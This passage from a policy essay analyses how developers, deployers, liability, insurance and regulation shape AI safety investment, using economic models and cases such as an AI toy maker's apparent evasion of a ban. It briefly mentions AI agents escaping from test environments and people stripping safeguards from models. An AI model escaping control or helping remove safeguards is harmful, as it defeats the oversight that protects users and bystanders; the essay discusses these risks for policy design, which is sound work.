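If p is 25 per cent and nobody returns after a ban, the average is four months. If half return, it is eight months. If checks at sign-up meant that only a tenth returned, it would fall to 4.4 months. A developer therefore has to know who its customers are for its bans to work.

PIRG's later tests suggest that most developers make little effort to find out how deployers will use their models. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the group signed up for developer access with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. Google forbids developers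 to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys for sale online whose makers claimed to use its Gemini models.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's ban on FoloToy worked. Within weeks, Futurism found that Kumma's web portal offered customers two versions of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. As Landymore explains, FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under a different name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. If it used an open-weight model, better sign-up checks at OpenAI could not have stopped it.

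OpenAI says its rules apply to every developer who uses its models and it runs classifiers to help protect minors. Those classifiers may catch many problems that never reach the news. Still, OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after an outside group had tested the bear.

Part of the explanation may be that a developer earns money from every account, while the harm falls mainly on the deployer's customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a party is likely to invest too little in prevention if it bears none of the loss.

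Finding the source of a failure is hard even for a developer that wants to act. Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observes that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries identify, isolate and correct a faulty part.

Some closed models run on customers' computers, where the developer has much less control. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told a court it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon has deployed them on classified systems. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise this because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. If its description is right, the company can decide whether to supply such a customer but cannot supervise how the customer then uses the models. An analyst judging how much control a developer has should therefore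 ask who runs the computers as well as whether the weights are public.

A ban also matters more to a toymaker, which has to rebuild and retest its product, than to someone seeking help with an attack, who can ask another model.

### When a rule for deployers lets the developer do less

The developer's own level of care may depend on what it expects deployers to do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, models this in a game with two moves. In its simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute. The developer brings the product to a safety level β₀, and the deployer then raises it to β₁ or leaves it alone. Customers pay r for each unit of safety in the finished product. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the deployer gets the rest:

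developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the one before. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company.

Suppose r is 2, the companies split the revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then receives 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, whichever of them supplied it. A company that has supplied x units has a marginal cost of 2x, so it stops at 0.5, where its marginal cost reaches 1. Without regulation, the developer supplies 0.5 and the deployer raises safety to 1.0. Each company receives 1.0 in revenue and spends 0.25 on safety, so it earns 0.75.

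Now suppose a regulator requires deployers to reach 0.8. The finished product is already safer than that, but the rule makes it less safe. If the developer supplies nothing, the deployer must now provide all 0.8 itself, whereas without the rule it would stop at 0.5. The developer then earns 0.8 with no costs, which is more than 0.75, so it supplies nothing and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The deployer's profit drops to 0.16, but that is still better than leaving the market.

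| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer supplies | Finished safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a floor on the deployer alone backfires if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. A lower floor changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by relying on the floor than it would save. A floor above 1.0 makes the product safer, but it leaves the deployer with no profit, so any further cost would drive the deployer out of the market.

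Safety floors of 0.6 for the developer and 1.2 for the deployer raise safety and leave both companies better off. Without rules, both stop improving safety too early, because an extra unit of safety brings in 2 but the company that pays for it receives only 1. They could promise each other to do more, but once the developer had kept its promise, the deployer would gain by breaking its own. The floors make both promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

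The example holds the revenue share fixed, but in the paper the companies bargain over it before either invests. Bargaining can prevent some of the damage. With a floor of 0.8, the split that maximises joint profit gives the developer slightly less than 40 per cent. With that share, the developer does best by supplying about 0.4, the deployer adds about 0.6, and safety stays at 1.0. The developer would earn less than under an equal split, but the deployer would gain enough to compensate it.

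Bargaining does not always help. If the floor is 0.98, the split that maximises joint profit gives the developer about 88 per cent, and safety falls to 0.98. Laufer and colleagues modelled the bargain in three ways and found in each case that floors just below the unregulated safety level reduced safety.

They also simulated one developer serving three fields, with both performance and safety requiring investment. A floor of 1.2 on the deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three fields. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the developer avoided this.

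### When deployers fill the gap that the developer leaves

In Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the developer also moves first, but several deployers compete for customers. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might offer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine, and the developer bears none of these losses directly.

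Both the developer and the deployers can make accidents rarer by training the model on more safety examples. If the developer uses n examples and a deployer adds k of its own, the deployer's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost when there is little safety training, and β determines how quickly training reduces accidents. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the developer's general examples fit a deployer's work less well than the deployer's own.

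Each example reduces accidents by less than the one before, so each deployer has a number of examples beyond which another isn't worth adding. The deployer adds enough to reach that number, and adds none if the developer has already provided that many.

Suppose 200 deployers each have a target of 120, an example costs 1 for anyone, and ρ is 0.5. The developer's examples then count as their square root, so 2,500 of them are worth 50 of a deployer's own, and each deployer adds the other 70. If the developer used 10,000 examples, worth 100, each deployer would add only 20. The finished products would be equally safe, because each deployer's cut of 50 would offset the developer's improvement. More examples from the developer would make the products safer only beyond 14,400, the point at which deployers stop adding any.

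The developer's choice still affects the total cost. With 2,500 examples, the developer and deployers together spend 2,500 + 200 × 70 = 16,500. With 10,000 examples, they would spend 14,000, the lowest possible total. But if the developer's fees capture only half of what it saves deployers, it stops at 2,500. Going to 10,000 would cost it another 7,500, and it would receive only 5,000 of the 10,000 that deployers would save. The deployers would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates its fee separately.

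Competition pushes the deployers the other way. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains those customers but the industry as a whole doesn't, so agencies invest more than would maximise their combined profit. In Tsoy's formulas, if ten firms sell services that are halfway to being perfect substitutes and β is 1, each firm's target is twice the level best for the industry.

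More competition does not always make products safer, because extra rivals also shrink each firm's sales, which leaves it with less to gain from avoiding accidents. With the same numbers, the target is a third lower in a market of ten firms than in a market of two. The industry's best level also differs from the public's, because it leaves out uncompensated harm to customers and bystanders.

A floor on deployers does not backfire in this model. If the floor is 100, nothing changes, because every deployer already reaches 120. If it is 150, each deployer adds 100 and the developer stays at 2,500. If the developer tried to save money by doing nothing, its deployers would need about 50 more examples each, or 10,000 in all, and would accept only a lower fee. The developer would save 2,500 but lose about 5,000.

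Moving the cost of accidents between the developer and deployer would not affect safety either. If a court made the developer pay part of what deployers now pay, the developer would raise its fees to match. This result depends on one of the companies already bearing the cost. A new liability for harm that neither had been paying for could change how much they invest.

Suppose one deployer, unlike those considered so far, bears so little of the cost of accidents that its target is only 20. The developer's 2,500 examples already give it 50, so the deployer adds nothing of its own. If the developer went to 10,000 examples, this deployer's product would improve from 50 to 100, while the careful deployers' products would stay at 120 because those deployers would cut their own contributions. Extra care from the developer therefore helps most where the deployer is careless and has nothing left to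 cut. But such a deployer would pay very little for the improvement, so the developer has little commercial reason to provide it.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers fairly minor errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and it assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. A pathogen release does not fit the model, because its victims are mostly strangers to the deployer and no fine could cover the damage. Neither Tsoy nor Laufer and colleagues allow deployers to make the product less safe than it was when they received it, so neither model can show what happens when deployers remove safeguards.

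### Which model is closer to the truth?

Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to differences in how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. How the developer is paid seems to matter most. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares before either invests, so a developer that does less can leave the deployer with a larger bill at no cost to itself. In Tsoy's model, they agree on the fee after the developer invests, and a worse AI model earns a lower fee.

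Changing only the payment in the earlier two-company example supports this. Suppose the developer invests first, and the companies then agree on a flat fee that equally splits what is left after the deployer's costs. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 1.0 instead of 0.5. The developer still supplies 0.5, so total safety is 1.5, and a floor of 0.8 has no effect. A floor of 1.6 would lead the developer to supply slightly more, about 0.53. The floor no longer backfires, although there is still only one deployer and the costs are the same.

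Researchers could therefore use contracts to help decide between the economic models. Many developers charge by the token, which looks more like Tsoy's fees than a fixed share of revenue. But a small deployer presumably pays the listed price and cannot negotiate. If that price does not depend on how safe the AI model is, a developer that cuts its safety work may lose little, and backfiring becomes more plausible again. Researchers could check whether safer AI models sell at higher prices after accounting for differences in ability.

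The models also differ on how deployers respond to a more careful developer. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a deployer not bound by a floor adds 0.5 whatever the developer has done, so a floor of 0.6 for the developer raises finished safety to 1.1. Tsoy's deployers cut back one for one, so a similar rule would only shift work from them to the developer until the developer passed the deployers' target. When a developer makes a hosted model safer, researchers could compare its deployers' spending on testing and filters before and after the change, using deployers of other companies' models as a comparison group. A matching fall in spending would support Tsoy's model, and no change would support the model by Laufer and colleagues.

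A rule that applied only to deployers in one industry would provide another test if some developers sold mainly to that industry and others did not. Researchers would need to test the developers' models before deployers added anything, and to know how safe the finished products were before the rule took effect. An official who checked only for compliance could conclude that the rule had worked even if safety had fallen, because every product would still meet the required minimum.

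Tsoy's model is probably more realistic for everyday errors in hosted products, because deployers pay for use and suffer when their chatbots embarrass them. For harm to outsiders, the most useful part of either model is the case of a careless deployer with a low safety target, where the developer's care may be nearly all that protects them.

### Conditions for making up the difference

A safer model can protect the customers of a thousand careless deployers at once, as in the earlier illustration of agent escapes with 1,003 actors. How much it makes up for the deployers' carelessness depends on whether they can remove the protection, whether they must do something the developer can't do for them, and whether they or their users can switch to another model.

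| Conditions | How far upstream care offsets downstream carelessness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's safeguard can stop the harm alone, deployers cannot remove it, and no other model would do | Fully, if the developer invests enough | Help with a pathogen when only one hosted model is above the threshold |
| The right safeguard depends on facts that the deployer knows best | Partly, and more if the developer asks for those facts | A chatbot in a children's toy |
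| Deployers can weaken the safeguard, but the developer can detect this and cut them off | Partly, because harm continues until the ban takes effect | A company that strips the safeguards from a hosted model |
| An equally capable model with weaker safeguards will soon be available | Fully at first, then hardly at all against people who switch | Writing exploits for unrepaired software |
| Protection requires an action that only the deployer can take | Not at all for the missing action | A hospital that ignores its chatbot's alerts |
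| Deployers can remove the safeguard, and the developer cannot withdraw the model | Not at all once they have removed it | An altered open-weight model |

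## Choosing standards, subsidies and liability to fit the risk

A careless deployer will pay little for a safer model, so the developer may have no commercial reason to supply one. Governments can create one with standards, subsidies or liability, but a policy that suits one aggregation rule can do harm under another.

In the example of ten firms, nine value a safe outcome at 20 and the tenth at 2, and each unit of effort costs 1. The table gives the group's net benefit under two policies and with no policy, assuming that firms left alone reach their best equilibrium.

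| Policy | Total effort | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169.9 | 169.9 | 84.1 |
| Every firm gives 2.90 | 153.0 | 143.0 | 143.0 |
| One keen firm gives 5.20 | 175.8 | 175.8 | 79.6 |

A common standard of 2.90 is the best policy under weakest link. Under total effort, the same standard makes the firms do 29 units of work when about five would be enough, leaving them worse off than with no policy. Paying one keen firm to do more is right under total effort and best shot, but under weakest link the firm's extra 4.5 units add no protection.

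### Weakest link: a standard, and help to meet it

Raising every firm to 2.90 makes each careful firm better off by 6.7, but the tenth firm's payoff falls from 0.3 to −1.0.

The tenth firm would therefore rather withdraw and get zero. A firm that earned more than 1.0 in ordinary profit from its AI product would stay and comply. The tenth firm's withdrawal would not harm the others. The remaining nine would settle at 3.00 in their best equilibrium, for a combined benefit of 144.0, slightly more than all ten get under the standard.

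Relocation is much worse. If the tenth firm moves somewhere without the standard and can still cause the disaster, it goes back to giving 0.69 and the chance of failure returns to 50 per cent. It will move if relocating costs less than the 1.3 it gains. The nine that stay must still give 2.90, so each has a payoff of 7.1, compared with 9.3 before the standard existed. A national standard for a weakest-link risk can therefore cost careful firms money without making anyone safer.

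The nine careful firms could instead pay the tenth to comply. If each pays about 0.15, the total of 1.35 covers the tenth firm's loss of 1.3 and still leaves each careful firm 6.5 better off. They should pay only after someone has checked that the tenth firm has reached 2.90.

Raising the money is a best-shot problem. Any one of the nine would gain by paying the whole 1.35 itself, but each would prefer that another pay, so all nine may wait. A levy collected by a regulator or trade association would solve this. A subsidy also gives firms a reason to appear more careless than they are, so it should depend on something hard to fake, such as a firm's size or revenue.

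Careful firms could also share tools that make safety cheaper. For the tenth firm to choose 2.90 without any standard, its cost per unit would have to fall from 1 to 0.11. Covering the difference would cost the others about 2.6, nearly twice as much as the conditional payment. But the firm would want to choose 2.90 anyway, which helps if the firm is in a country where nobody can inspect it.

### Best shot: pay one provider and make it share

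When the shared good is a test for a dangerous fault, a keen firm left alone puts in 3.00 instead of the best level, 5.20. The extra work would leave the firm 1.3 worse off but the others 7.2 better off in total, so a funder would only have to offer the firm slightly more than 1.3 to do it.

The funder can offer a contract or a prize. A contract names the provider, which prevents teams from duplicating work or all waiting for someone else to do it. A prize is better when the funder could recognise a solution but cannot predict who will find it. That may be true of safeguards that still work after someone modifies an open-weight model. However, several teams may do the full work for one prize.

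Funders should make sharing a condition of payment, because the money is largely wasted if the winner keeps the result to itself. If the result is a dangerous tool, funders can require the winner to share only what the tool produces, such as the repairs that came out of Project Glasswing.

International bodies often try to include everyone, which can also be wasteful. Arce and Sandler analyse a three-player better-shot game in which the combined payoff is 22 if two players contribute fully and the third contributes nothing, but 21 if all three contribute fully. Small clubs are therefore enough for better-shot goods, and outsiders benefit without joining. In the matching weaker-link game, it is best for all three players to contribute.

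Members of a club must still decide who does the work. Arce and Sandler suggest that members agree in advance on a signal that will assign the roles. In one of their two-player games, each player's expected payoff is 1.5 if both choose at random, because sometimes neither acts. It rises to 2 if an institution tells each player what to do and ensures that at least one always acts. Similarly, the location of a crisis can determine which NATO countries send peacekeepers. AI labs could agree to take turns investigating serious flaws.

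### Total effort: quotas and charges

When efforts add up, a regulator should care about the total effort and its cost, and can let the firms decide who does the work. A quota of 0.52 for each of the ten firms would reach the optimum of 5.20. If the tenth firm could do the work at half the usual cost, equal quotas would cost 4.9 in total. If firms could trade their quotas, the other nine would pay the tenth to do everything, and the total cost would fall to 2.6.

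A charge on harm works in a similar way. In the disinformation example, the safeguard would have lost the provider money, even though its benefit to society was well above its cost. A charge equal to the harm to others would make the safeguard worth buying. But the state would have to measure how much false content each provider produces, which would give officials a dangerous say over what is false. Charging large platforms for fake accounts they fail to remove would be less accurate but safer.

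### Who should pay damages

Under total effort, Varian recommends a fine on whoever can reduce the chance of failure most cheaply, equal to the losses that a failure imposes on everyone else. With two firms, the fined firm's payoff is

v₁P(X) − v₂[1 − P(X)] − c₁x₁

where v₂ is the other firm's loss. Varian's paper prints a plus sign before v₂, which would mean that the firm profited from a failure. This is a slip, and his results follow from the minus sign.

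If the law fines one of the nine keen firms 162 for a failure, that firm has 182 at stake, including its own 20, and supplies the optimal 5.20. The other nine firms do nothing, which is efficient. If a failure would also do 1,000 of harm to outsiders, the fine should be 1,162, and the firm would supply 7.07.

The firm that can prevent harm at the lowest cost may be unable to bear that cost. Suppose again that the tenth firm can work at half the usual cost. A fine of 180 would lead it to supply 5.90, but its payoff would be −1.4. It would rather leave the market, so a government that wants it to do the work has to pay it.

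Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. If its payment goes to the other firms as compensation, they lose nothing in a failure and have no reason to take care. This does no damage under total effort, where the other firms had no work to do, but it does serious damage under weakest link, where one firm's care is useless unless the others match it.

Varian therefore recommends a *negligence* rule for weakest-link risks. A court sets a standard of due care at the level that is best for society, and only a firm that falls short pays for the others' losses. In the example, the standard is 2.90. If nine firms met it and the tenth stayed at 0.69, the tenth would face a 50 per cent chance of owing 180, so it would comply or leave.

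A standard also gives everyone the same numerical target. Most weakest-link groups in the Vienna experiment failed without one, so requiring "reasonable care" may achieve much less than a specific requirement, such as blocking a stated share of attempts in a named test.

According to Varian, a negligence rule can also work under total effort. But a court that chooses negligence because it is unsure of the aggregation rule would still have to set the standard, which depends on that rule. Under total effort, the right standard is 5.20 for one firm and zero for the others, so a court that misjudged the aggregation rule would set the wrong standard.

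Chinese courts already lean towards a negligence standard for AI software. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion from the country's top court, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. The official commentary adds that the duty of care on developers and providers, relative to users, rises as systems become more autonomous. That makes sense where users can no longer supervise what an agent does, but it could also lead users who can still supervise it to take less care.

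Strict liability suits agent escapes better, because under the independent-chances rule each deployer's care helps no matter what the others do. Suppose a deployer has a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of an escape that would cost everyone $1 billion in total. If it must pay the full $1 billion, halving the chance saves it $50,000 a year on average, compared with about $45 in the earlier illustration, where it bore only its own loss.

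### Firms that cannot pay

A deployer with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if it owes $1 billion in damages, so halving its chance of an escape saves it only $250 a year. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof*. The problem is worst for catastrophes, because the damages would exceed the assets of even large companies.

Insurance can restore the incentive to reduce risk that the deployer's small size had removed. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would have to charge the deployer about $100,000 a year, and could offer a $50,000 discount for halving the risk. But the law would have to require the deployer to buy this policy, because without insurance it expects to lose only $500 a year.

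Insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, since the insurer pays for a failure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. They can make customers bear part of the loss, inspect their practices, refuse cover or fund safety research. In other industries, insurers have sometimes done these things well, and sometimes underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking.

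Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurers are most useful for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, who cannot punish a firm the way customers already do when its products are faulty. He proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. He would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be insuring itself.

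A mutual is particularly attractive when safety is a weakest-link problem. Each member pays towards the others' failures, so careful members have a reason to inspect careless ones and help them improve, much as the nine firms might pay the tenth. Trout adds that a disaster like the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives careful members another reason to do so.

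But a mutual insurer for a few major developers leaves out small deployers and foreign developers of open-weight models. Trout also finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party liable regardless of fault, or makes that party the only one liable. Placing this liability on the developer suits harms that the developer can prevent alone. If a hospital also has to act on its chatbot's alerts to prevent harm, the hospital should remain liable too.

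### Whom current rules reach

An official can check a law against a classification by asking whether it binds the actors whose care determines the outcome.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers supplying the EU, and firms that modify models heavily | People who remove safeguards with little computing power |
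| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Developers of smaller models, and nearly all deployers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Much the same actors as in California |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Six companies | Every other developer, and all other deployers |
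| China's draft export controls | Draft, with registration already compulsory | Exporters of 23 AI technologies | Developers of models already published, and providers of online access |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act excuses open-source developers from some of the paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk, so the full duties apply to developers who supply the most capable open-weight models in the EU.

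Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the people who do it don't take on those duties.

Lowering the threshold would probably waste effort, since regulators could not stop everyone who alters models. They would do better to make anyone who publishes a model first show how dangerous it becomes when altered. A toymaker that lightly adapts a model escapes the duties on model developers, and this gap matters more for everyday errors. If the EU tried to close the gap with a standard for deployers alone, the standard could backfire in the way described in the last section.

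California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's law is similar but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

Neither law specifies how safe a model must be, so the two laws don't set a minimum standard for misuse. Each company writes its own framework, and could publish a weak one and keep to it. The reporting rules are more valuable because detection is close to a best-shot problem. One developer's report of a new kind of agent failure could help every other developer, provided that the state passes the warning on. Both laws are almost irrelevant to disinformation, because models too small to meet the computing threshold are good enough to produce it.

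Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results, and the text allows that these steps might later become law. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though they attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed to it.

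The companies have since accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists three tasks due by 31 December: forming a safety team, hiring the auditor and announcing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord suits dangers that only the leading labs can create. It could also reduce agent escapes if auditors examine the labs' own test environments, where several serious incidents began. It does much less about misuse, which would fall most if the least careful developer improved. If mostly careful developers sign, even perfect compliance would not address the main weakness, which is the conduct of the least careful.

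China announced its draft on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's aim is partly to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own. According to the ministry's explanation in Xie and Huang's *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of Export Catalogue* (2026, in Chinese), China would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026, in Chinese) adds that the restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

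Public comments closed on 15 November. China's commerce ministry (2026) requires exporters of the listed technologies to register until the final catalogue takes effect.

The draft would restrict open-weight releases only lightly. Technology that is already public is exempt, and Xie and Huang report that new open-source releases would get licences almost automatically. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with state television, which said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already gone through the registration system to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

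The draft makes open release one of the easiest steps to take, even though it is the only one that nobody can undo. For limiting misuse, this is nearly the opposite of what the weakest-link rule recommends. The exemption for access through websites and apps is reasonable because the developer can still monitor users and cut them off. The exemption for published models also reduces safety very little, since people already have copies. But automatically licensing a new and more capable model removes the last chance to check it before release.

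China has reasons for this choice, including the spread of its models abroad and the benefits of open research. The licensing system could later work as a safety standard if the ministry asked each applicant for tests of a deliberately altered version of its model, and refused any model that could seriously help an attacker.

American developers would then have less reason to fear that their restraint was pointless, and Chinese officials would want similar limits on American releases. AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel suits detection because a warning from either country can protect both. A shared minimum standard for open releases would be harder to agree on, but only two governments would have to agree to cover most of the strongest models, and fixed pairs did far better than large groups in the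 weakest-link experiments.
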